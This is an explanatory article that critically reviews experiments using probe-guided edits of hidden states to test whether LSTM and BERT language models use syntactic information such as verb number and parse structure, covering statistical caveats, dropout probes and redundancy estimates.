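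Poor storage of the subject's number is therefore at most a partial explanation of the errors, and in controlled sentences competition from the attractor explains them better. A successful edit at the subject does not show which explanation is right, because strengthening the subject's number would help either way, by replacing a bad value or by outweighing the attractor.

### One step towards the correct number

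Giulianelli and colleagues trained four new probes for the edit, one for the hidden activation and one for the memory cell in each of the two layers. They paused the network after the subject and moved each of the four vectors one step of size 0.5 along the gradient of its own probe, towards the correct number of the verb. The network then processed the rest of the sentence without further edits.

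Gradient steps from a logistic probe shrink as its prediction nears the target, so the edit mostly affects states that the probe classifies incorrectly. If the probe gives the wrong number a probability of 0.8, the vector moves eight times as far as it would at 0.1.

The effect lasted beyond the subject. Probe accuracy rose immediately in the edited vectors, as it was bound to, but it also stayed higher over the following words, and in some components the improvement grew. Accuracy rose in the gates as well, which the researchers had not edited. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, give the equations of this network, which show how the change gets there. The forget gate, for example, is

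$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the layer's hidden activation at the previous word, and $\sigma$ converts each entry to a value between 0 and 1. The matrices $W_f$ and $V_f$ and the vector $b_f$ are learned during training. The other two gates have the same form, so an edit to the hidden activation at the subject changes all three gates at the next word. The edited memory cell directly affects the next word's memory cell through the term $f_t \circ c_{t-1}$.

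The edit raised agreement accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense variants. Giulianelli and colleagues illustrate the change with the sentence "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", whose subject is "estimate". They label the word scores perplexities, but a perplexity cannot be negative, and the values look like natural logarithms of probabilities.

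| | issued | in | 2003 | suggests | suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | −8.472 | −1.243 | −3.951 | −5.753 | −5.698 |
| With the edit | −8.472 | −1.268 | −3.970 | −5.691 | −6.436 |

Without the edit, the scores convert to probabilities of 0.335% for "suggest" and 0.317% for "suggests", so the network narrowly favours the wrong form. With the edit, the probabilities are 0.160% and 0.338%, so the right form is about twice as probable as the wrong one. Almost all of the change comes from the wrong form, whose probability halves, while the right form's rises by only 6%. The score for "issued" stays the same because the network had predicted that word before the edit. The words "in" and "2003" each become about 2% less probable, so the edit affected the verb's number far more than the words before it. But this sentence was easy to correct, since the two forms were almost equally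 probable and no plural noun stood between subject and verb.

### How strong is the evidence?

The percentages correspond to small numbers of sentences. The edit raised the number of correct sentences from 32 to 35 in the original set and from 261 to 279 in the nonsense set. These are net gains, since some sentences may have changed for the worse. Errors fell from nine to six in the original set and from 108 to 90 in the nonsense set, so most remained. A net gain of three sentences is too small to support a conclusion. If only three sentences had changed, all three would have improved by chance one time in eight. The net gain of 18 in the nonsense set is better evidence, although the nine variants of a sentence share its structure and function words and are not independent tests.

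Giulianelli and colleagues made one check for side effects, comparing the network's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) with and without the edit on a small set of sentences. They report no strong differences but give no figures. This makes general damage unlikely but does not show that the direction of the edit mattered. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports a control edit, such as a random change of the same size.

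A purely random change would be a weak control because the real edit used the correct answer, moving the states one way for singular subjects and the opposite way for plural ones. A fairer control would do the same along a random direction, with steps of equal length. The gain would probably be small, since a random direction in a 650-dimensional space has little in common with any direction the network uses for number, but without this comparison there is no baseline for the real gain. Lakretz and colleagues included a similar baseline in their deletion experiments. Deleting the ten units that track the most recent noun lowered accuracy on simple sentences significantly more than deleting random sets of ten, of which they tried 1,000.

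Even so, the edit directly tests whether the network uses a property, which probe accuracy cannot show. Hupkes contrasts the edit with control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed and in which a probe has to learn labels that the network cannot represent, such as random ones. A probe that succeeds is powerful enough to have worked out the real property by itself, but its success does not show whether it did. In the edit, changing the states along the probes' gradients moved verb choices in the predicted direction, at least on the nonsense sentences, so the features that the probes read probably overlap with those the network uses to choose a verb.

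### Repair and flipping

The edit always pushed the network's state towards the correct number, so where the network was already right, the edit could only confirm its choice. The experiment therefore shows that editing the probed features changes some wrong choices, but not that the right choices depend on those features. A researcher could test that by pushing the state for a plural subject towards "singular" and checking whether the network switches to the singular verb. The edit also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so the network could not achieve the same gain in accuracy on new text. The later use of probe-guided edits to repair question answering has the same limitation. A separate issue is whether number counts as syntax, because it is also a property of the noun by itself.

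De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, did flip the verb's number in the same LSTM, without using a probe. They replaced a few entries of the hidden state at the subject with fixed values:

$$\hat{h} = (1-m)\circ h + m\circ b$$

The vector $m$ contains a 1 for each unit to overwrite and a 0 for every other unit, and $b$ holds the new values. The researchers trained both to make the verb form that the network had favoured less probable relative to the other form. One penalty kept the number of overwritten units small, and another discouraged changes to the network's remaining predictions. On average, overwriting five of the 1,300 units flipped the verb in 88.8% of sentences. When the researchers overwrote units at every word before the verb, the success rate rose to 99.3% with about three units. The single edit at the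 subject also worked on five newly trained networks, with an average success rate of 88.7%.

These results are much stronger than the 2018 repair, but they address a different question. De Cao and colleagues trained their edit to change the verb, so it is unsurprising that it did. It is more informative that the same few units and values worked across 1,000 evaluation sentences, although these came from templates with only 20 subject nouns and 15 verbs. Without the penalty on other changes, the edit again used five units and succeeded 88.0% of the time, so the penalty did not reduce success. The researchers take this as a sign that the units do little besides handling number. But because the experiment did not use a probe, it cannot show whether a probe for number would read the same units.

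The location of the units is also a reason for caution in using probe accuracy to choose where to edit. When De Cao and colleagues edited only at the subject, all the units they found were in the first layer, although the 2018 probes predicted number best from the second. They found the two second-layer number units of Lakretz and colleagues only when they edited at every word. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the units they overwrote at the subject start the memory of its number, and that other units or the memory cells then maintain it.

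Agreement in Italian LSTMs depends on similarly few units. In a later study by Lakretz and others, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), deleting three of 1,300 units reduced gender agreement accuracy, averaged over 20 networks, almost to chance when the intervening noun had the other gender.

Singular and plural may also respond differently to an edit. Jumelet and colleagues divided the English network's predictions into contributions from individual words and its fixed bias terms. They found that plural verbs depend strongly on the subject, while singular verbs are closer to a default that the network predicts without much evidence. An edit towards "singular" might therefore work mainly by removing evidence for the plural, which would fit the fall of "suggest" in the example. An edit towards "plural" would instead have to add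 evidence for the plural. Giulianelli and colleagues report one accuracy for singular and plural combined, so their figures do not show whether the repair worked equally well in both directions.

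## Switching between two parses in masked-word BERT

The LSTM edit had one target per sentence, the correct grammatical number. In 2021, Tucker and colleagues instead used sentences with two valid parses. They edited the same hidden states once towards each parse and compared BERT's predictions for a masked word whose form or word class depends on the parse.

Comparing the two edits controls for some side effects. Any edit moves the hidden states away from the values BERT computed, and this alone may disturb its predictions. If both edits cause the same disturbance, it cancels out in the comparison and only the effect of the target parse remains. Both edits also share a probe, a starting point and an optimiser, so each is a closer match for the other than a random change would be. The match is imperfect because BERT's original states may already favour one parse. The edit towards the other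 parse would then have to move the states further and might disturb the predictions more.

### Model, probes and edits

Tucker and colleagues used the larger BERT, trained with whole-word masking, which hides all the pieces of a word together. Its input vectors and 24 layers give 25 places to read and edit hidden states. At each place, they trained a linear depth probe, a linear distance probe, a two-layer distance probe, and a three-layer distance probe, for a total of 100 probes. The multi-layer probes used ReLU and had 1,024 units in each hidden layer.

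Tucker and colleagues trained the probes on 5,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, count 39,831 sentences in its training portion, so the probes learned from about an eighth of what was available. Tucker and colleagues also limited training to 30 passes through the data. In their 2022 follow-up, they allowed up to 100 passes and obtained more accurate probes. All four types of probe still performed well on unseen Treebank sentences in 2021, and the multi-layer distance probes did better than the linear one.

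The researchers made the edits with Adam, running it until the probe loss stopped improving. The 303 test sentences, two parses, four probes and 25 layers give 60,600 possible edits. Making them all on one desktop graphics card would take less than 17 hours in batches, but could take six weeks one at a time.

### The test sentences

The coordination set has 243 sentences of the form "The woman saw the boy and the dog ____ falling", which Tucker and colleagues generated from one template with five slots and three words for each slot. In the plural parse, "the boy and the dog" is one phrase, and in the singular parse, "the dog" starts a new clause. Every noun in the set is singular, so a plural verb is right only if "the boy and the dog" is its subject. This makes the set a better test of syntax than the LSTM experiment, in which the subject noun itself was singular or plural.

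The other set has 60 sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ____ ran". An adverb in the blank fits the parse in which the vet ran, and a noun or pronoun fits the one in which the dog scratched the vet. The researchers call the set NP/Z, because the first verb has either a noun phrase or nothing ("zero") as its object. Psychologists have long used such sentences, without the blank, to study the garden-path effect, in which readers first take "the vet" as the object of "scratched" and have to revise when they reach "ran". A 2004 study by Tabor and Hutchins supplied 24 of the sentences. The researchers generated the other 36 from ten words to give their statistical tests more power, and the two groups produced similar results.

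### Measuring a shift

BERT assigns a probability to each of more than 30,000 vocabulary entries, but Tucker and colleagues looked only at a short list of candidates for each set of sentences. For coordination, the candidates were "was", "is", "were", "are" and "as". In the 2022 study, they counted "as" with the plural verbs, presumably because "saw the boy and the dog as tall" keeps the two nouns in one phrase. For the garden-path sentences, they collected 18 words from BERT's most likely predictions before and after the edits. They rescaled the candidates' probabilities to sum to one, then added up the probabilities of the words that fit each parse.

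Rescaling can hide the damage an edit does to BERT's predictions. Suppose BERT gives "was" a probability of 0.60 and "were" 0.20 before an edit, and 0.04 and 0.02 after it. The plural share rises from 25% to 33%, although BERT now puts 94% of its probability on other words. Tucker and colleagues do not report how much total probability the candidates kept. The risk is smaller for the garden-path sentences, because their candidate list includes words that BERT favoured after an edit.

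The researchers tested the shifts with one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, using a threshold of p < 0.01. This test ranks the changes in each sentence by size and checks whether the increases outrank the decreases by more than chance would explain. At each layer, the researchers compared an edited state with the original, and compared the edits towards the two parses with each other.

### Following two sentences through the edits

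In the usual dependency analysis of "The woman saw the boy and the dog ____ falling", "boy" and "dog" are one edge apart in the plural parse. In the singular parse they are three edges apart, because the path between them runs through "saw" and "falling". An edit towards the plural parse therefore leaves the hidden states of the two nouns closer together, by the probe's distance measure, than an edit towards the singular parse. "Dog" and "falling" are two edges apart in the plural parse and one in the singular, so the plural edit leaves them farther apart. If the upper layers use such distances to find the verb's subject, the plural edit should favour "were" and the singular edit "was". Edits made with the distance probes produced this pattern on average over the set.

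For the garden-path set, Tucker and colleagues show the result for one sentence, "As the author wrote the book ____ grew". The two parses differ in a single edge. "Book" attaches to "grew" in the adverb parse, where the book grew, and to "wrote" in the noun parse, where the author wrote it. Moving this edge changes many of the distances between words in the tree.

| Word | Edges from "book", adverb parse | Edges from "book", noun parse | Depth, adverb parse | Depth, noun parse |
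|---|---|---|---|---|
| As | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| the | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| author | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| wrote | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| book | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (blank) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| grew | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Before any edit, BERT predicted "it" or "they", which fit the noun parse. The researchers then used the three-layer distance probe to edit the hidden states at layer 5. Editing towards the noun parse further raised the probability of words like "it" and "they", and editing towards the adverb parse raised the probability of adverbs such as "suddenly". The adverb result is more informative because it went against BERT's original predictions.

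The researchers also recovered a dependency tree from each edited state, and both trees matched their targets. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) builds dependency trees with Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and repeatedly adds the word closest to those already linked. A matching tree confirms that the optimiser reached its target, but it is not independent evidence about BERT because the distances come from a probe.

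### Results by layer

The three-layer distance probe gave the clearest results. Tucker and colleagues plot the average shifts and list the layers where the shifts were significant, but they do not give the sizes in the text.

| Test set | Words counted | Share higher than with the original states | Share higher than after the edit towards the other parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination, plural edit | Plural candidates | Layers 6 to 14, among others | Layers 4 to 21 |
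| Garden-path, adverb edit | Adverbs | Layers 4 to 13 | Layers 5 to 19 |

In the garden-path results, the adverb edit at layer 4 raised the share of adverbs, but not significantly more than the noun edit did. If the adverb edit had been compared only with the original, this would have counted as a success. From layer 14 to layer 19, the two edits differed as predicted, but the adverb edit did not reliably raise the share of adverbs above its original level. The difference at these layers must be partly due to the noun edit, which left adverbs with a lower share.

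The effects fade towards the top of the network, as expected if BERT has already used the structure to choose a word by then. At the lowest layers, the probes may read syntax less well, and later layers may recover the original parse from the words. The best layer for reading a parse is not always the best one to edit. Hewitt and Manning's distance probe recovered most edges from layer 15 of the larger BERT, but the garden-path edit at that layer no longer raised adverbs above their original level.

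Even a tiny shift can be statistically significant if it occurs in most of 243 sentences. The test also assumes that the sentences are independent, but those in each set share a template and most of their words. Tucker and colleagues don't mention a correction for running so many tests. With 25 independent tests at this threshold, at least one would come out significant by chance 22% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain runs of nine or more neighbouring layers in two different sets, but neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their results don't count as separate confirmations.

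### Why distance probes worked and depth probes did not

The depth probe also predicted parses well, but its edits did not consistently change BERT's word choices. Adding layers to the probe did not help. Tucker and colleagues concluded that BERT relies on a distance-based representation of syntax when it predicts masked words. The difference between the probes' results is good evidence that edits from accurate probes can have different effects. It is weaker evidence that BERT ignores depth, because depth targets contain less information about the change of parse.

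In the sentence about the author, switching parses changes 12 of the 28 distances between words but only two of the eight depths, those of "book" and its article. Depths also do not determine which word "book" attaches to. In the noun parse it has a depth of two, so it could attach to any word with a depth of one, including the blank and "wrote". *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) gives a proof that distances and undirected trees correspond one to one, so a full set of distances determines which words are linked. Distances do not determine which word in each link is the head, but that does not matter here because the two parses link different words.

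The treatment of the masked word may matter even more. Its depth is one in both parses, and the gradient of the depth loss moves each word according to its own depth alone. The two depth edits therefore move the masked word's hidden state along the same path, and can differ there only if one runs longer. Any other difference between them is in the states of "book" and its article, and can reach the masked word only through attention in later layers. The distance edits change the masked word's state directly, because the word should be two edges from "book" in one parse and three in the other. The usual analysis of the coordination sentences also gives the masked word the same depth in both parses.

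This account predicts weaker effects for depth, but not necessarily none. It fits the 2022 study, in which Tucker and colleagues found that once they used dropout probes, depth edits changed masked-word predictions, though less than distance edits did.

### Why deeper probes did better

Among the distance probes, those with two or three layers shifted BERT's predictions more effectively than the linear one. One possible reason is that they follow the hidden states more closely. Let $f(h)$ be the output of the probe's layers for a hidden state $h$. The predicted distance and its derivative are then

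$$D_{ij} = \|f(h_i)-f(h_j)\|^2, \qquad \frac{\partial D_{ij}}{\partial h_i} = 2\,J(h_i)^T\big(f(h_i)-f(h_j)\big)$$

The matrix $J(h_i)$ contains the derivatives of $f$ at $h_i$. For a linear probe it equals $B$ everywhere, but for a multi-layer probe it depends on the word's current state. If BERT encodes the same relation differently in different contexts, only a multi-layer probe can adapt its edit.

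The deeper probes were more accurate, so their advantage may reflect better training results rather than non-linear syntax in BERT. They may also have moved the hidden states further before their loss stopped improving, and Tucker and colleagues do not compare the lengths of the edits. Matching the probes for accuracy and the edits for length would help separate these explanations.

### Simple and expressive probes

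The result bears on the dispute over how powerful a probe should be. The case for simple probes rests largely on control tasks, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced. For parsing, the paper assigned each vocabulary word one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe can learn these assignments only by memorising them. On hidden states from the recurrent model ELMo, the simplest probe found a word's real head 89.0% of the time and followed the arbitrary rule 82.4% of the time. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 92.3% on real heads and 93.0% on the arbitrary rule, so its success on real syntax is weak evidence about ELMo. The deeper probes for BERT had hidden layers of about the same width.

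Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a hidden state $R$ and a linguistic label $T$, which is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

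Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty left once $R$ is known, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average cross-entropy loss. A lower loss gives a tighter bound, so on this view a researcher should always choose the most accurate probe, however complex. This view also rejects the distinction between a probe that "learned the task" and one that "read the representation".

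Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of their argument. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, the states contain exactly as much information about the parse as the sentence does, so the best probe estimates a property of English sentences, not of BERT. *Pareto Probing* (2020) accepts this point and argues against judging a probe by accuracy alone or by complexity alone. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found that the controls proposed by the two camps are nearly equivalent in theory and usually favour the same probes in practice.

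Counterfactual embeddings allow a test that neither side used, which is whether edits through a probe change the model's output as the target implies. A probe that worked out the parse by itself, from features that BERT's upper layers ignore, would fail this test no matter how accurate it was. The deeper distance probes passed more convincingly than the linear one, and Tucker and colleagues concluded that the usual advice to prefer simple probes may be misleading. Canby and colleagues later found support for this conclusion, with non-linear edits more reliable than linear ones in almost every comparison.

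However, an expressive probe that passes the test could still give misleading results. The Treebank sentences contain their verbs, so a powerful probe could learn to use a verb's number as a clue to its subject. An edit through that probe might then directly change the number stored at the blank, and BERT would predict "were" without using the new parse. The garden-path sentences do not depend on number, but a similar shortcut could involve word class.

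Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how far expressive tools can mislead in a related experiment. They trained an invertible map from a model's hidden states to the variables of a proposed algorithm. They replaced the value of a variable with its value from another input, mapped the result back, and checked whether the model's output changed as it would under the algorithm. One task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. With a sufficiently complex non-linear map, the outputs matched the algorithm's perfectly even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for it.

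This counts against assuming that a more complex tool describes the model better because it succeeds more often. It does not refute the BERT result, because Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to produce the required outputs, whereas Tucker, Qian and Levy trained their probes only on parses, and that training did not reward changes in BERT's word choices.

### How far the result extends

The experiment covers two kinds of ambiguity in English. The coordination set uses 15 content words in one template, and more than half of the garden-path set uses ten, so the edits could depend on features of these particular sentences. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that distance probes are more likely to link words that are close together and that they represent deep structures poorly. In the coordination example, the singular parse links "saw" with "boy" and "dog" with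 "falling", each pair two places apart. The plural parse links "boy" with "dog" and with "falling", three and five places away. The singular parse may therefore be easier for the probe to represent, which would make the two edits unequal.

The 2021 masked-word results also come from a single trained model. In 2022 Tucker and colleagues repeated the test on the smaller BERT, with five newly trained sets of probes and 150 garden-path sentences. Ordinary distance probes again shifted the predictions as expected, and ordinary depth probes had little or no effect. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model or one set of probes, but the two BERTs have the same design and similar training. The 2021 edits had no consistent effect on a BERT trained further to answer questions, so the result does not necessarily hold even for closely related models.

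Probe accuracy cannot show whether a model uses syntax. Agarwal and colleagues trained syntax probes on 32 models and compared the probes' accuracy with the models' ability to prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Across all grammatical phenomena, the accuracy of a linear distance probe explained only about 5% of the differences in this ability between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant. They made no edits, so their study does not show which models use the parses that the probes find. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports some evidence of structure-sensitive processing in GPT-OSS, a much newer open-weight model from OpenAI. The effects of interventions on the model followed sentence structure at least in part, not just word order.

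## Question-answering BERT: a null result and its revision

The question-answering model in the 2021 study was a BERT that had the same number of layers as the masked-word model and was further trained on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Given a text and a question, it answers by selecting a stretch of the text. It gives every word two probabilities, one that the answer starts there and one that it ends there.

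Tucker and colleagues wrote two sets of ambiguous prompts for this model. The relative-clause set has 192 prompts, each with a sentence like "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" and a question that asks who was desperate. The two possible answers, "rich men" and "The smart women and rich men", end at the same word, so the researchers looked at where the answer starts and added up the start probabilities of the words in the first noun phrase. The other set has 144 prompts like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?", built from nine pairs of verb and object, such as "poked" and "stick".

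The probes predicted parses well from this model's hidden states, and the trees recovered from the edited states had the intended structure, but the answers barely changed to match. Even with the three-layer distance probe, which had worked best on masked words, the choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of parse. On the relative-clause set, the average probability that the answer started in the first noun phrase stayed above roughly 0.8 for every probe, so the model's answers strongly favoured the reading in which the clause covers both groups. Edits towards that reading could raise the probability only a little. Edits towards the other reading could have lowered it a lot, but did not consistently lower it.

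Tucker and colleagues concluded that the model may not use the syntactic information that the probes detect. The same method had worked on the masked-word model, which made a fault in the method less likely, and Gauthier and Levy had found that training a model for a specific task makes its representations less like those of humans. Tucker and colleagues added that their result could not prove this conclusion. For example, the model might use syntax through features that the probes ignore, a possibility they tested in their 2022 study.

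### Two copies of the same information

The 2022 study explains the problem with a simplified hidden state that contains the same vector twice. Each copy encodes the whole dependency structure of the sentence:

$$z = [\,z_{\text{dep}}^{1},\; z_{\text{dep}}^{2}\,], \qquad z_{\text{dep}}^{1} = z_{\text{dep}}^{2}$$

Suppose the upper layers compute their output from the first copy only. The model then uses syntax, in the sense that changing $z_{\text{dep}}^{1}$ changes the output. A probe needs only one copy to predict the parse, and it may learn to rely only on the second. Then the gradient of the probe loss with respect to the first copy is zero, so gradient descent changes only the second copy. The output stays the same, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, and the experiment gives a false negative.

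A recent experiment on truthfulness shows that a probe and a model can rely on largely different features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False", though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing features on both lists flipped the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed, while removing features aligned only with the probe flipped it for 6%. These features may not be copies of the same information, so the experiment supports the general concern about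 mismatched features more than the specific explanation that the mismatch comes from redundancy.

### Estimating redundancy in BERT

To find out whether BERT's hidden states contain redundant syntax at all, Tucker and colleagues split each 768-number state at layer 4 into its first and second halves, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. They then estimated how much information each half, and the whole state $Z$, carries about the word's depth $D$ in the parse tree. If the halves carried entirely separate information, the whole would carry at least as much as the two combined. Redundancy shows up as a shortfall:

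$$I(Z;D) < I(Z_1;D) + I(Z_2;D)$$

The estimates are in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) and are averaged over five trials, with standard deviations below 0.2. "Inference" refers to a BERT model trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | First half | Second half | Whole state | Sum of halves minus whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
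| Question-answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

In the masked-word model, adding the first half to the second raises the estimate by only 0.1 nats, so most of the first half's information about depth is also in the second.

The estimates come from a method called MINE, which trains a network $T$ to tell real pairs of hidden state and depth from shuffled ones. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, give the bound that the network maximises:

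$$I(Z;D) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

Here $P$ stands for the real pairs and $Q$ for the shuffled ones. A lower bound may fall further short of the true value for the whole state than for the halves, which would make the halves look redundant when they were not. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found that the existing bounds become strongly biased or highly variable when the true information is large. Song and Ermon checked whether estimates double, as they should, when the data consist of two independent pairs instead of one. On images, estimators of this type failed the check when the information was high. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) adds that most estimators do poorly when batches are small and the true information is large,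 and Tucker and colleagues used batches of 32.

Most of this objection fails for word depth, because a hidden state cannot carry more information about depth than there is uncertainty about depth. That uncertainty is at most the logarithm of the number of possible depths. If the masked-word model's halves carried separate information, the whole would contain at least 4.8 nats. This would require at least 122 equally common depths, far more than English sentences have. So if the estimates for each half are roughly right, the halves must carry some of the same information.

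Those estimates may be somewhat high. Even 2.7 nats requires 15 equally common depths, and the words in real sentences are not spread so evenly. MINE can overestimate because it subtracts the logarithm of an average over a small batch, which tends to be too low. Still, an excess of 2.1 nats leaves a wide margin for error.

The test therefore gives good evidence of redundancy, but only for depth at layer 4. It does not show whether the probe and the upper layers rely on different parts of the state, as a false negative requires.

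### Why masking spreads the gradient

Tucker and colleagues first considered training many probes, each on a different subset of the hidden state's entries, so that together the probes would have to use every entry that carries information about syntax. A dropout probe approximates this collection with a single network. During training, a dropout layer in front of the probe sets a random share $\alpha$ of the inputs to zero, chosen anew for each batch. The researchers switch the layer off before making edits.

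For example, suppose a linear probe predicts a property $y$ as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ both encode $y$. If the inputs are identical, only the sum of the weights affects the prediction. The weights $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ all fit the data equally well, so the training loss does not favour using both copies.

Now let training set each input to zero with probability $\alpha$, and multiply the surviving inputs by $1/(1-\alpha)$ to keep their average unchanged. A probe that relies on one copy fails completely whenever that copy is missing, while a probe that relies on both still has the other. Averaging the squared error over all possible masks gives

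$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \textstyle\sum_j w_j I_j x_j\big)^2\Big] = \big(y - \textstyle\sum_j w_j x_j\big)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

where $I_j$ is 0 for a masked input and $1/(1-\alpha)$ for a surviving one. The first term is the ordinary error. The second is a penalty on squared weights, and for a fixed sum of weights it is smallest when the two are equal. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $x_1 = x_2 = y = 1$, the weights $(0, 1)$ have an average loss of 0.667, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ have half that. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, derives the same result for linear regression in general. Dropout there amounts to a form of ridge regression, a method that penalises squared weights and gives identical inputs identical weights.

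Real copies are unlikely to be identical, and small differences make an ordinary probe more selective about which copies it uses. Suppose $x_1$ equals $y$ exactly, while $x_2$ is $y$ plus random noise with a quarter of $y$'s variance. The best probe uses only $x_1$ without masking but uses both inputs with masking. Each gradient step changes the inputs in proportion to their weights, so masking also changes the edits.

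| Training | Weight on clean copy | Weight on noisy copy | Change in clean copy | Change in noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dropout of 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 1.66 | 1.02 |

The last two columns give the edit that changes the probe's prediction by one unit. If the upper layers rely on the noisy copy, an edit through the ordinary probe cannot affect them, but an edit through the dropout probe can.

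In this example, however, the dropout probe is less accurate, because it gives weight to a noisy input when a clean one is available. Its weights are also smaller overall, so the hidden state has to move almost twice as far for the same change in the prediction. An experimenter who stops both edits at the same probe loss may therefore be comparing edits of different lengths.

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) extends the connection to logistic regression, where it holds approximately. The probes in the 2022 study had three layers, so the linear calculation explains the tendency but does not predict the numbers.

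BERT's redundancy may have a similar origin, since its developers used dropout inside the network during training. According to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), developers of large language models now often omit dropout because training on each text only once causes little overfitting. If dropout did cause much of BERT's redundancy, ordinary probes may miss less in models trained without it.

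### Edits with and without dropout

Tucker and colleagues tested dropout probes on versions of the smaller BERT, training each probe five times from different random starting points. A dropout rate of zero gives an ordinary probe, which served as the baseline for every comparison.

In the masked-word model, ordinary probes reproduced the 2021 pattern. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the effects on the coordination sentences were much larger, and depth edits now shifted the verb towards the number that the target parse implies. The earlier failure of depth probes was therefore at least partly a false negative.

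The researchers used three sets of prompts for the question-answering model, which had been fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0. A new coordination set has 256 prompts like "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" The answer is "the women" if "the women were tall" is a separate clause, and "the men and the women" if both groups are the subject of "were". The other two sets follow the 2021 designs, with about 192 relative-clause prompts and 256 prompts about telescopes and sticks.

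On the coordination set, ordinary depth probes gave noisy results, and ordinary distance probes had a small effect in the expected direction. With a dropout rate of 0.4, both kinds of probe had much larger and more stable effects. Edits towards the parse with both groups as the subject made the answer more likely to start at the first noun phrase, and edits towards the other parse made it less likely. At layer 2, for example, the probabilities after the two edits differed by at most 2 percentage points with ordinary distance probes and by about 20 points with a dropout rate of 0.5.

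The relative-clause and telescope sets showed smaller effects, and Tucker and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a weaker link between these structures and its answers. To compare dropout rates, they averaged the difference between the two edits over all layers. For depth probes, every positive dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.9 gave a larger average effect than no dropout on all three sets, so the result is unlikely to depend on one well-chosen rate.

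Better parsing does not explain the larger effects, because dropout made the probes less accurate, as in the linear example. Distance probes matched the true distances between words less closely, and depth probes identified the root of the tree less often. The most accurate probe was thus not the best one for editing, which weighs against choosing probes by accuracy alone.

### No effect in the inference models

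Dropout probes did not produce an effect in every model. Tucker and colleagues also trained two BERTs to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. One model, NLI (short for "natural language inference"), learned from a large general collection of sentence pairs. The other, NLI-HANS, also learned from HANS, a set of pairs that can't be judged reliably from simple cues such as shared words. Their test accuracies were 86% and 93%.

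A typical test prompt pairs "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" with "The keys are green". The second sentence follows if "which are green" describes the keys, but not if it describes only the cabinets. Both models always answered that it follows, before and after the edits. No edit shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 1%, using distance probes with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 and stopping losses from 0.05 to 0.3.

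This null result is stronger than the one from 2021, because the same kind of probe had revealed effects in two related models. But the models in this test always gave the same answer, which makes the result hard to interpret. If a model gives "follows" a probability of 99.9%, an edit can divide the odds by seven and still lower the probability by less than one percentage point. The scores that the models convert into probabilities would show whether the edits had such an effect, but Tucker and colleagues do not report them.

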